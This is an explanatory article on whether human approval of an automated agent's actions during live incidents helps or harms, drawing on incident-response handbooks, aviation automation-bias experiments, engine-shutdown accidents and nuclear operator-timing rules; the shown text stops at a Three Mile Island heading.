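# Human confirmation of autonomous agents' actions during live incidents

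## What a human confirmation is and what it can add

Human confirmation is a safeguard in which a person reviews an action proposed by an automated system and approves or rejects it before the system carries it out. Waiting for that decision does the most damage during an emergency, because the harm continues in the meantime.

Suppose the checkout of an online shop starts failing at 3 a.m. An automated system reads the error logs, traces the fault to one production service (a program that real customers depend on), and sends the on-call engineer a proposal to restart it, with an Approve button. The engineer has been awake for ninety seconds, and customers can't pay until someone acts.

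The failing checkout is an *incident*, an event that is causing harm or disruption now and that responders are trying to stop. The restart is a *mitigation*, an action that limits the harm whether or not anyone knows the cause. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, tells responders to mitigate first and look for the root cause afterwards. It describes an outage in which European customers could not create new clusters of machines for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Google concluded in its review that a crude rollback to known good software, made as soon as responders knew roughly where the fault was, would have ended the outage about two hours sooner.

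Crude actions can also do damage. The same chapter calls such mitigations "blunt instruments" and describes a 2017 failure of Google's home speakers in which engineers moved traffic away from a struggling data-centre cluster, and the errors then appeared in other clusters. Requiring confirmation therefore lowers the risk of harm from hasty action but raises the risk of harm from delay.

The system that messaged the engineer is an *agent*, an automated system that investigates, chooses actions and can carry them out. Recent agents mostly run on a language model. Their ability to act separates them from older aids. Google's *Incident management guide*, for instance, recommends tools that suggest mitigating actions to the person on call, who then performs them.

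### Consent, veto and standing permission

A *confirmation*, in the strict sense, is a person's explicit approval of one specific proposed action before the agent carries it out. Organisations can apply human judgement to an agent's work in other ways, and a phone that needs a software update illustrates the main ones.

- *Consent*: the phone asks "Install now?" and does nothing until the owner taps yes. The machine may not act until a person confirms.
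- *Veto*: the phone announces that it will restart in ten minutes unless the owner postpones it. The machine acts unless a person stops it.
- *Standing permission*: months ago the owner switched on a setting that allows security updates overnight while the phone is charging. A person has approved a defined class of actions in advance, under stated conditions.

If the engineer sleeps through the message, the checkout stays broken when the agent needs consent, whereas the restart goes ahead when the engineer only has a veto. Standing permission lets the engineer decide at a calmer time, but they must judge a whole class of actions without having seen the specific case.

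Aviation researchers call the first two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. These preferences are sensible, but they are weak evidence of which arrangement works better.

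### Roles and checklists

Emergency organisations had to work out who decides, and how, long before software could propose anything. Two of their tools recur throughout this subject.

One is the assigned role. In 1970, fires in California killed 16 people and destroyed 700 structures within 13 days, and poor communication and coordination hampered the agencies fighting them. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* describes how a joint programme of federal, state and local fire services then designed a common command structure, agreed on its terms and procedures in 1976 and had it in wide use across Southern California by 1981. Technology companies later borrowed this structure. In their version, an *incident commander* directs the response and assigns the other roles, an operator (Google's title is operations lead) makes the changes to the system, and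 a recorder writes down what people did and when.

At PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, the commander must not touch the system. PagerDuty's training guide, *Incident Commander*, tells the commander to ask the experts which actions are available and how risky each one is, choose one, and then ask everyone on the call a set question, "Are there any strong objections?" This gives the people on the call a veto. The guide recommends this wording because "Does everyone agree?" makes people talk over one another while the quiet ones stay quiet. The commander then assigns the task to a named person with a time limit and waits for that person to acknowledge it. The guide also holds that a wrong decision is better than none, a strong claim that fits a restart better than deleting a database.

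The recorder matters because responders need to undo changes. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* gives an example log entry noting that somebody is restarting a particular server to clear a stuck lock. Google's *Managing Incidents* likewise has someone track how far the system has moved from its normal state, so that engineers can restore it. A 2015 article in a journal of the computing association USENIX describes an engineer whose uncoordinated changes made an outage far worse. It recommends clear roles, which it says give people more freedom to act because they need not second-guess their colleagues. An agent that can restart servers also needs a clear role, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it may do without asking and who can approve the rest.

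The other tool is the checklist, which comes in two kinds. With what the Flight Safety Foundation calls a "do list", one crew member reads each item aloud and the other performs it immediately. With a "verification list", the crew sets up the aircraft first, then one pilot challenges ("flaps?") and the other checks and answers. Degani and Wiener (1991), who observed 42 airline crews for a NASA report, explain that challenge and response has two safeguards, because the list backs up the crew's memory and the pilots back up each other. A do list lacks the first safeguard, so if an interruption makes the crew skip a line, they can easily miss the mistake.

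Most emergency checklists are read-and-do, because crews have not memorised the procedures. However, Boorman (2001) notes that a small number of Boeing's electronic checklists include steps so urgent that the crew performs them from memory and confirms them against the list later.

### What the confirming person can contribute

The person may know a fact that the agent has no access to. For example, a colleague may be halfway through moving a database by hand and have told the team over lunch, but no log shows that a restart would lose the work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, similarly argues for human judgement on the grounds that neither an automated system nor its designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment.

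The person may also supply *a second diagnosis*. For example, an engineer might look at the same failing service, decide that the fault lies with the payment provider, and see that a restart would not help. A second diagnosis is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the agent's. An engineer who only reads the agent's summary and finds it convincing will not catch an error in how the agent read the logs.

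A human confirmation can also add *authority to accept a loss*. The restart may cut off four hundred customers in the middle of an order. Better diagnosis can't settle whether to accept that for the sake of everyone else, because the answer depends on what the business is willing to give up. Someone with the authority to make that choice has to make it, either during the incident or in advance through a standing permission.

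The authority to accept a loss and the knowledge to check a diagnosis may belong to different people. PagerDuty says its incident commanders need no deep technical knowledge. A commander who approves a restart can therefore accept the loss but may be unable to check the diagnosis, while the engineer who knows the service best may have no authority to cut off customers. A single Approve button doesn't show whether the organisation is asking someone to accept the loss or to check the diagnosis.

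Finally, a confirmation provides *accountability*, because a named person must answer for the action afterwards. Unlike the hidden fact, the second diagnosis and the authority to accept a loss, accountability cannot by itself change what the agent does. It may lead the engineer to look harder, but any improvement then comes from what the engineer finds.

### Automation bias and ceremonial confirmation

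People who could add something when confirming an action often do not. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, such as by approving a bad restart. Its starkest example, which involves neither AI nor an emergency, is the UK Post Office's wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, after a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Those who relied on the system had substantial evidence that it was wrong, but found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters had stolen money.

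Time pressure makes proposed actions harder to check. Olson and Sarter (2001) found in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* that pilots often missed conflicts in the actions a flight computer proposed, especially when they had to hurry.

A *ceremonial confirmation* is one that the person would have given whatever the machine proposed, so it changes no outcome. Its causes include bias, a screen that shows too little to judge by, a deadline too short for reading, and a workplace in which nobody ever presses Reject. It can also happen between two people with no computer involved. In 1988 the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The crew had gone through the checklist and made the proper callouts. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023) recounts that investigators found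 less than a second between each challenge and its response, which left little time to do or check anything.

Repetition seems to be a large part of the cause. Degani and Wiener point out that short-haul pilots run the normal checklists three to ten times a day, and that one airline's list for starting, taxiing and taking off had 81 items. Pilots there worried about poor discipline, and some pilots facing long lists check only the items they think could kill them. Airlines also used the list as a "dumping site" for problems that managers wanted to show they had dealt with, and each such addition lowered pilots' respect for the whole procedure. Pilots still respect emergency checklists, which they rarely need. An organisation that asks people to confirm every trivial command should expect them to lose respect for confirmation and skip checks too.

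### When a confirmation pays

Whether to require a confirmation is partly a matter of arithmetic. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a criterion for giving a failure-detection task either to a person or to a machine. It weighs the misses and false alarms of each by what they cost and by how likely a failure is to begin with. The same reasoning extends to a person who checks a machine's proposals. On average, a confirmation is worth having if

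p·d·L > t·c + (1−p)·f·M

The left side is the benefit. Here p is the chance that a proposal is wrong, and L is the loss from carrying out a wrong action, beyond what the incident would have cost anyway. The *catch rate* d is the share of wrong proposals that the person rejects. The right side is the cost. Confirmation delays every proposal, right or wrong, by t minutes, and each minute of delay costs c. The person also rejects a share f of the right proposals, and each of these *false rejections* costs M.

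The numbers in this example are invented, and all losses are in minutes of outage. Suppose one proposal in twenty is wrong (p = 5%), and a wrong action adds ten hours of outage (L = 600). The engineer takes five minutes to answer (t = 5), and each minute of waiting adds a minute of outage (c = 1). The engineer also refuses 2% of the good proposals (f = 2%), and each such refusal prolongs the outage by half an hour (M = 30). Confirmation then adds an average of 5 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 30 = 5.57 minutes of outage per proposal. It saves an average of 0.05 × 600 × d minutes, or 30 minutes times the catch rate. Confirmation therefore reduces total outage only if the engineer catches more than about 19% of the wrong proposals. Catching half of them saves 15 minutes per proposal on average, and catching a tenth saves 3.

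Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer:

| Invented case | Benefit (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50% | 15 | 5.57 | Yes |
| Catches 10% | 3 | 5.57 | No |
| Catches 10%, answers in 1 minute | 3 | 1.57 | Yes |
| Catches 50%, answers in 15 minutes | 15 | 15.57 | No |
| Catches 50%, but only 1% of proposals are wrong | 3 | 5.59 | No |
| Tosses a coin | 15 | 19.25 | No |
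| Approves everything | 0 | 5 | No |

The coin-tosser has the same catch rate as the careful engineer in the top row but still does harm, because the coin also rejects half of the good proposals. A catch rate therefore means little without the false rejection rate. Confirmation can do more harm than good when the agent is more reliable. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, the engineer would have to catch about 93% of the bad ones to break even, unless the rare mistakes are also much more damaging. Experimenters have begun to measure catch rates for people who approve AI agents' commands, but few organisations are likely to know their own.

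The inequality omits some important factors. It treats the delay and the catch rate as independent, but a one-minute review will usually catch less than a five-minute one. It uses an average loss, which overrates a person who stops many small mistakes but misses the one disaster. An organisation that could not survive that disaster may reasonably want a confirmation step even if it fails the test on average. The inequality also treats each proposal separately, although an engineer is more tired by the fortieth request of a night than at the first.

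The person confirming can also lack the skill to catch a bad action. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator when designers leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. An engineer who only approves restarts gets little practice at diagnosing failures, and may catch fewer bad actions over the years without anyone noticing. Requiring confirmations does not fix this by itself.

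The inequality also omits the effects of blame on the engineer and the organisation. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, Dekker recalls the former NASA researcher Charles Billings's argument that the human controller must have full authority over what happens because everyone will hold the controller responsible in the end. An engineer with ninety seconds, a one-line summary and an Approve button has the responsibility but very little of the authority. The organisation may still want the button, because it can then name someone when customers or regulators ask who decided.

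## Airline pilots confirming an engine shutdown or a computer's plan

Airline pilots confirm each other's actions when they shut down an engine, and they accept or refuse plans that the aircraft's computers produce. Psychologists have tested people on both tasks in simulators, usually by planting an error and counting how many people catch it. The results give some idea of how often people catch errors under time pressure, and accident investigations show what can happen when a pilot misses one.

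### Shutting down an engine

One of an airliner's two pilots, the *pilot flying*, controls the aircraft, while the other, the *pilot monitoring*, watches the instruments, handles the radio and reads the checklists. If a fire warning sounds just after take-off, the pilot flying concentrates on the climb, and the crew normally waits until the aircraft is a few hundred feet up before dealing with the engine. The pilots then agree which engine has the problem and begin to shut it down.

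To shut down an engine in an emergency on a Boeing 737, the crew closes its thrust lever, moves its fuel lever to cut-off and pulls its fire handle. These are among the urgent steps that crews do from memory and then check against the checklist. For each control, one pilot puts a hand on it and names it, and the other must confirm that it belongs to the right engine before the first pilot moves it.

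Procedures require confirmation for these controls in particular because a mistake with them can be disastrous and hard to undo. A crew that closes the wrong thrust lever can push it forward again, but an engine without fuel stops, and the aircraft may lose height in the time it takes to restart it. Pulling the fire handle also cuts off the engine's hydraulics and generator, and turning it releases extinguishing gas that the crew cannot put back. Most airliners have only two engines, so a crew that shuts down the healthy one may have no useful thrust left. Since the check takes only a few seconds and can prevent such a mistake, it is worth requiring even if the second pilot catches only a small share of errors.

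Confirming a shutdown takes attention, though. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, a NASA study of how pilots follow each other's actions, quotes one pilot's account of a shutdown. The captain put a hand on the control for the second engine and named it, and the other pilot looked down, verified the hand's position and called "pull". The reporting pilot kept watching the captain's hands through the rest of the checklist. Meanwhile, the crew flew past their intended airport and then landed at the wrong one.

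Segal argues that visibly reaching for a control is a safeguard because it gives the other pilot a moment to object. In an imaginary aircraft that obeyed thoughts alone, the copilot would learn of a mistake only when the aircraft responded, too late to intervene. An AI agent that runs commands as soon as it chooses them gives its human colleagues no time to object, and a confirmation step restores that time. The second pilot must also be able to see. *Cockpit Smoke Prompts Call for More Realistic Training* (Werfelman, 2026) describes a bird strike on a Boeing 737-8 leaving New Orleans that filled the flight deck with thick, acrid smoke.

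Looking at a hand can confirm that it is on the lever for the left engine, but not that the left engine is the damaged one. The pilots have to establish that earlier by reading the engine instruments. BCA (2017), a business aviation magazine, cites a list of 17 incidents in which crews of airline, military transport or business aircraft shut down the wrong engine. In the best-known case, in 1989, a British Midland crew whose left engine was failing shut down the right one.

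*Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a study of emergency steps that pilots perform from memory, warns that acting before analysing the situation may aggravate it and make the original fault harder to find. People also tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and discount the rest. If one pilot wrongly calls out "left engine fire", a second pilot who hears this before looking at the instruments may start from the same mistaken belief.

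### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated trips in which the automation sometimes missed an event or gave a false message. In one case, the display that reports engine problems showed a false fire warning. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

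In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thus rejected a possible defense of their own actions, that losing a healthy engine is less dangerous than ignoring a real fire.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing how they had decided were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An engineer who says "I checked the error rate before I approved it" may likewise be sincere but wrong, so a record of what the engineer actually opened is better evidence for an incident review than an interview.

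The pilots' experiment could not show whether the false message caused the lapse or whether busy people overlook instruments anyway. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that separated these explanations. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

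Over 100 events, the aid failed to alert students to six events and gave six wrong directives. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23% of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They knew that it made mistakes and had the means to spot them, but often did not look. Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who worked alone. An organisation that tracks only its average results could therefore see an improvement while its staff were getting worse at catching the aid's errors.

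### Two people against one

Adding another person could help or hurt. People often work harder at familiar tasks when others are present, but tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a similar simulated flight. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "copilot" shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties. The aid again gave six wrong directives.

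The second person made no measurable difference. Nor did adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen. Across all the crews, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives, which amounts to a catch rate of about 46%. Only the training mattered:

| What the experimenters told the crew | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's directives | 3.84 | 36% |
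| You must verify them | 3.31 | 45% |
| You must verify them, and people tend to over-rely on aids like this one | 2.59 | 57% |

The first two groups did not differ reliably, so ordering people to verify had little effect by itself. Explaining the bias led people to follow fewer wrong directives, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

The result for pairs is surprising. If one person catches 46% of wrong directives and a second person checks independently with the same skill, both will miss about 29% (0.54 × 0.54), so a pair should follow fewer than two of the six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment was large enough to detect that improvement, although it could have missed a benefit of less than about one directive in six. The two students evidently did not check independently. They looked at the same screen, heard from the same aid, and could each assume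 that the other was watching.

The experiment is a limited guide to airline cockpits because its copilots were students doing sums for course credit, not professionals, and the pilot could press the button without waiting for them to confirm. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adding a second person to monitor than against requiring a second person to check a lever before anyone moves it. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which professional two-pilot crews still showed automation bias, but that study had no lone pilots for comparison.

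### Paper and electronic checklists

An electronic checklist can also do part of the confirming. Around 1990, NASA researchers built two electronic checklists for an advanced flight simulator and compared them with a paper one. In the manual version, a pilot touched each item on a screen, and the system then sensed whether the crew had done it and turned unfinished items amber. The automatic version sensed items as soon as the list opened and showed completed ones in green, so the pilot had to handle only incomplete items and those the system could not sense. The system could sense about 70% of the checklist items.

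Twelve two-pilot crews from one airline flew the same trips, with four crews using each checklist. The final take-off included a simulated bird strike. A fire warning lit up for nine seconds, and both engines lost performance. The right engine was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust, so shutting down the left one was a mistake.

Aviation Today reported that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing. These percentages describe very few crews. Segal, who reused the recordings, reports that one of the four crews with paper checklists shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight crews with either electronic version. The 75% is therefore probably three crews out of four. Nobody had tested the difference statistically. If the type of checklist had no effect, a difference at least as large as one in four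 against five in eight, in the same direction, would still occur about 27% of the time.

On the same flights, however, an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit rated the crews with the automatic checklist highest for communication and decision-making, at 4.3 out of 5 against about 3.9 for the paper crews. All twelve crews landed safely. The crews that kept both engines running had talked more about the state of the aircraft. This is consistent with discussion helping diagnosis, but the better crews may simply have talked more.

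*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) warns of a "potential down-side" to full automation. Designers add automatic sensing to back up the pilot's own look at the controls, but if the pilot sees a green line and stops looking, the sensor becomes the only check. This argument is plausible, and Skitka's experiments support it better than the paper's own study, which had only four crews per checklist.

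### Accepting a flight computer's plan

An engineer approving an agent's proposal is much more like a pilot accepting a descent plan from the flight computer than a pilot confirming an engine shutdown, because during a shutdown the pilot is checking another person rather than a machine.

Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions, called clearances, and the pilots had to decide whether to let the automation carry out the actions it proposed. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself contained incompatible requirements, such as a height the aircraft could not reach at the required speed. In others, the clearance was sound, but the automation implemented it in an unsuitable way.

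The pilots were particularly bad at noticing faults in how the automation carried out a clearance. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed this on poor feedback from the system and on pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why pilots easily miss extra actions by the automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments. Instead, they look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. For example, when a controller changes the landing runway, the pilot enters the new runway and confirms that it appears in the flight plan. On some aircraft, the computer also deletes every height restriction on the way down, because the old ones may no longer apply.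 The pilot can miss this deletion because they were checking only for the new runway.

An engineer who approves a restart faces the same problem if the agent's command also empties a queue of unpaid orders. The engineer will see that the service came back and may not notice that the queue is empty. A useful confirmation screen would need to list everything the command will change, with the changes nobody requested at the top.

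Pilots can miss important information even when the flight computer makes it available. The computer holds far more data than it can show at once, so a pilot must first realise that a fact matters and then remember which page it is on. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

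In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. A second pilot who checked only the digits would have confirmed the entry.

Olson and Sarter's results show that requiring consent does not guarantee an informed decision. They did not test the same pilots with a veto, so their results cannot show whether consent is the worse arrangement.

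### When a veto comes too early or too late

When time was short, the airline pilots surveyed leaned towards having a veto over automation's actions rather than having to consent to them. Olson and Sarter's pilots were also worst at spotting conflicts when time was short. About 78% of the surveyed pilots said automation had surprised them at some point, and many had found overriding it too easy, too difficult or both.

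Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined what holding a veto requires of a person. They studied a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when necessary. Because no such system existed, they gathered four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display, gave them pages from an invented future rulebook and introduced a failure. An aircraft reported that it was starting to climb, and then its radio and height-reporting equipment stopped working, with a wave of rush-hour traffic about to cross its path.

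Some of the group expected the silent aircraft to head for the nearest suitable airport, while others thought it might continue to its home base, where its airline had maintenance staff. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once, and another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". If every pilot announced each manoeuvre in advance, the messages would overwhelm the controller. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would leave aircraft in the same airspace following different rules and might push them closer together. The group also doubted that a general warning would help, because nobody knew what to warn the pilots about. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

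Dekker and Woods call a controller's decision about when to step in a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, and must restrict many aircraft because it is not yet clear which ones are in danger. By the time the controller knows, there may be too little time left to help. Supervisors of newly automated steel plants in the 1970s faced a similar problem. They could not see how the automation was already correcting a fault or tell whether their own action would interfere, and they often let problems grow.

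An alarm that tells the supervisor when to intervene only shifts the difficulty of choosing the right moment to whoever sets its threshold. A sensitive alarm sounds before the supervisor can do anything useful, and a less sensitive one sounds when the problem is already serious. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead report continuously how much trouble it is having, so that the supervisor can investigate a problem while it is still developing.

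They also doubt that experience will resolve the dilemma. Controllers who intervene early never find out whether the danger would have arisen otherwise, so they may gradually wait longer, until a near miss frightens them into intervening early again.

This was an exploratory exercise with six participants and no time limit, and it did not measure how often a veto works. The task was also harder than vetoing one announced restart, where the engineer at least knows what will happen and when. The dilemma applies more fully to an engineer who lets an agent handle a whole incident and may take over at any point.

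A veto also requires controls that let pilots override the automation. In April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. According to Olson, the automation then trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots pushed the controls to descend. They did not understand what was counteracting their inputs, and the autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing harder. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

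### TransAsia Flight 235

On 4 February 2015, TransAsia Airways Flight 235, an ATR 72-600 with two propeller engines, took off from Taipei's Songshan Airport. When a system on this type of aircraft detects an engine failure during take-off, it *feathers* that engine's propeller (turns the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag) and raises the power of the other engine.

During the climb, this system feathered the right propeller. FlightGlobal, reporting on the final investigation by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, says that an intermittent electrical fault in the right engine's feathering unit may have triggered the feathering. The automation carried out the correct sequence for a failed engine, but probably on a false signal. Neither engine had broken down, as the title of Fear of Landing's *Losing Two Functional Engines* (2016) indicates. But only the left propeller was still pulling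 the aircraft along, and that was what mattered to the pilots.

The captain, who was flying, reduced power on the left engine and then shut it down. AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015) puts the shutdown 46 seconds after the right propeller feathered automatically. The aircraft lost speed, stall warnings sounded, and it crashed into the Keelung River about three minutes after take-off, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. Eight seconds before impact, the captain said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle," according to Chen and Jiang's *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane's only working engine*.

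The aircraft carried three qualified pilots, including another experienced captain in the right-hand seat. The crew also had time to confirm the lever, since doing so takes far less than 46 seconds.

According to the Council's findings, as reproduced by AeroInside, the airline's procedure required the crew to identify what had failed before touching anything, but they did not. This left the captain confused about the fault, and the captain reduced power on the working engine. The crew then departed from the procedure for an engine failure at take-off, and the captain shut that engine down. If a captain wrongly believes that the left engine has failed, checking that the captain's hand is on the left lever will not reveal the mistake. Only someone who read the instruments separately and insisted on what they showed could have stopped the captain. Code7700, a website for professional pilots,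 concludes in its case study that the other pilot could have been more assertive.

AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016) reports that, besides the crew's errors, the Council found deficient management of flight operations at the airline and insufficient oversight by Taiwan's aviation regulator.

### Whether a second person helps

The accounts Segal collected from a NASA database of voluntary crew reports include clear successes. In one, a captain heard a warning horn during take-off and began to reduce power to stop, not knowing that the first officer had just set off the horn by changing the setting of the aircraft's tail. The first officer and the third crew member both said that it was too late to stop and explained the horn, and the take-off continued safely. In another, a first officer noticed that the captain, who had diabetes, had become unresponsive, and told the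 captain to eat. The captain recovered within minutes.

Voluntary reports cannot show how often a second pilot misses something, but observing flights can. The Flight Safety Foundation has published observations from 60 flights, on which observers recorded 899 departures from good procedure. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring and 194 involved the use of checklists. On one flight, the first officer left a cabin-pressure switch in the wrong position, and the two pilots then went through two more checklists covering the same panel without noticing the error.

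In each of the successes in Segal's reports, the second person had information of their own, either because they had moved the control or because they were watching a colleague rather than a display. The pilots with the pressure switch and the students in pairs each looked at the same panel or screen as a partner they could rely on. A second person is therefore likely to add more if they start from different evidence, for instance by reading the engine instruments and naming the failed engine before the first pilot does. None of these experiments tested that arrangement directly.

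Mosier and colleagues tested whether their pilots would check more carefully if they had to answer for the result. Imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Similarly, the more Skitka's students felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility, the more of its wrong directives they followed, with a correlation of 0.66.

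It is hard to say whether feeling responsible makes pilots check more. Mosier and colleagues noticed the link only when they went back over their data, and conscientious people may both feel more responsible and check more. An airline that could produce the feeling through training or selection might get better checking, but the experiment gives no reason to think it could do so by telling pilots they will have to answer for the outcome.

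## Nuclear control rooms, where early actions need no confirmation

The most urgent actions in a nuclear power plant happen without anyone confirming them. When pressure, temperature or water level passes a set limit, the protection system inserts control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. At first the fuel still gives off roughly 6% of its full-power heat, enough to melt it, so other safety systems start pumping in emergency cooling water. Engineers chose the limits and regulators reviewed them years earlier, so these actions were in effect approved in advance.

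One reason for leaving people out of early actions is that they make more mistakes under sudden stress. In *Item B-17*, a cost-benefit estimate from 1982, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff had not measured these rates, and they called the uncertainties in their estimate very large.

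### How long the plant must manage alone

To get a licence, a plant's owner must show by calculation that the plant would survive a list of possible accidents. An operator's action earns *credit* if this safety analysis is allowed to rely on it. The analysis should normally not rely on any operator action for about the first 30 minutes, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

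Suppose an alarm at noon shows that the reactor will need a second supply of cooling water by 12:50. The owner estimates that the crew will understand the problem by 12:18, but the analysis must assume they do nothing before 12:30. If opening the valves takes 12 minutes, the crew finishes at 12:42, with eight minutes to spare. If it takes 25 minutes, they finish at 12:55, which is too late, and the owner needs a bigger tank or an automatic valve.

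ONR acknowledges that its 30-minute rule is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule requires designers to build safety systems large enough to cope while the crew recovers from the shock and sorts through the alarms. Germany also applies a 30-minute rule, and WENRA, the association of Western European regulators, expects one for existing reactors. WENRA counts the 30 minutes from when the fault occurs, whereas ONR counts them from when the control room receives the signal.

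The American standard, ANS-58.8, sets times that depend on the event. An earlier edition is ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), and the current one is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). An early draft allowed 5 minutes before the first manual action in fairly common incidents, 10 minutes in infrequent ones and 20 minutes in the most severe accidents. It then added at least 45 seconds for operating each switch and checking that it had worked. If the action was needed sooner, the designer had to automate it.

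Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, compared the draft's times with the behaviour of 24 crews in a control-room simulator. They timed each crew from the first signal to its first significant action in ten events, including these six:

| Simulated event | Draft allowance | Time by which about 95% of crews had acted |
|---|---|---|
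| Damaged fuel | 20 min | 22 s |
| Loss of outside power | 10 min | 55 s |
| Relief valve stuck open | 10 min | 5 min 50 s |
| Turbine shutdown | 5 min | 54 s |
| Leaking condenser tube | 5 min | 5 min 22 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 min | 6 min 27 s |

The crews took no longer over severe events than over mild ones. Their response time seemed to depend on how clearly the instruments showed the problem. Damaged fuel set off an unmistakable alarm that called for a familiar response. But somebody had to leave the main panel and read a temperature recorder at the back to find out which relief valve was stuck.

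These times are probably shorter than they would be in a real plant. The crews had four or five members, more than usual, and expected something to go wrong. A quick first action also doesn't prove that the crew understood the event.

The NRC never turned the time standard into a general requirement. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee recommended against relying on it to settle the question of operator actions, because its technical basis was not available for review. The NRC staff eventually closed the question without new rules, citing better training, new emergency procedures and risk studies of each plant.

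### Earning credit for a faster action

A plant's owner can ask for credit for an earlier manual action, but has to justify it. At an existing plant, ONR expects the owner to explain why automation is not reasonably practicable. The owner must then show that the alarm is unambiguous, the written instructions make the action simple, and the crew trains for it regularly and can tell from the instruments whether it worked. The time estimate must include a margin. WENRA also expects crews to practise the procedure in a full simulator.

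Under another condition in ANS-58.8, quoted in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), operators may perform a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design limits. The NRC also checks whether the crew could recover from likely errors and how long recovery would take.

The Salem plant in New Jersey failed this kind of review. During a coolant leak, its operators would eventually have to switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to recirculated water, which took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure and assumed the crew would have 11.3 minutes. The NRC found that when the owner tested crews on the new timing, it left out the possibility that an important valve would fail to close automatically, because the simulator could not reproduce that failure. The owner's analysis also left out credible operator errors.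 A company that relies on an engineer to approve an agent's action within five minutes could make the same mistake if it timed only alert staff approving correct proposals.

For some actions, a time much shorter than 30 minutes is justified. ONR's example is a crane driver who hears an alarm while moving a load. The driver is already paying attention, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

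ONR also treats starting a safety system differently from stopping one. Operators should be able to start it before the automatic signal arrives, and to step in if it fails, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing danger. The accident at Three Mile Island shows why a regulator might want this.

### Three Mile Island

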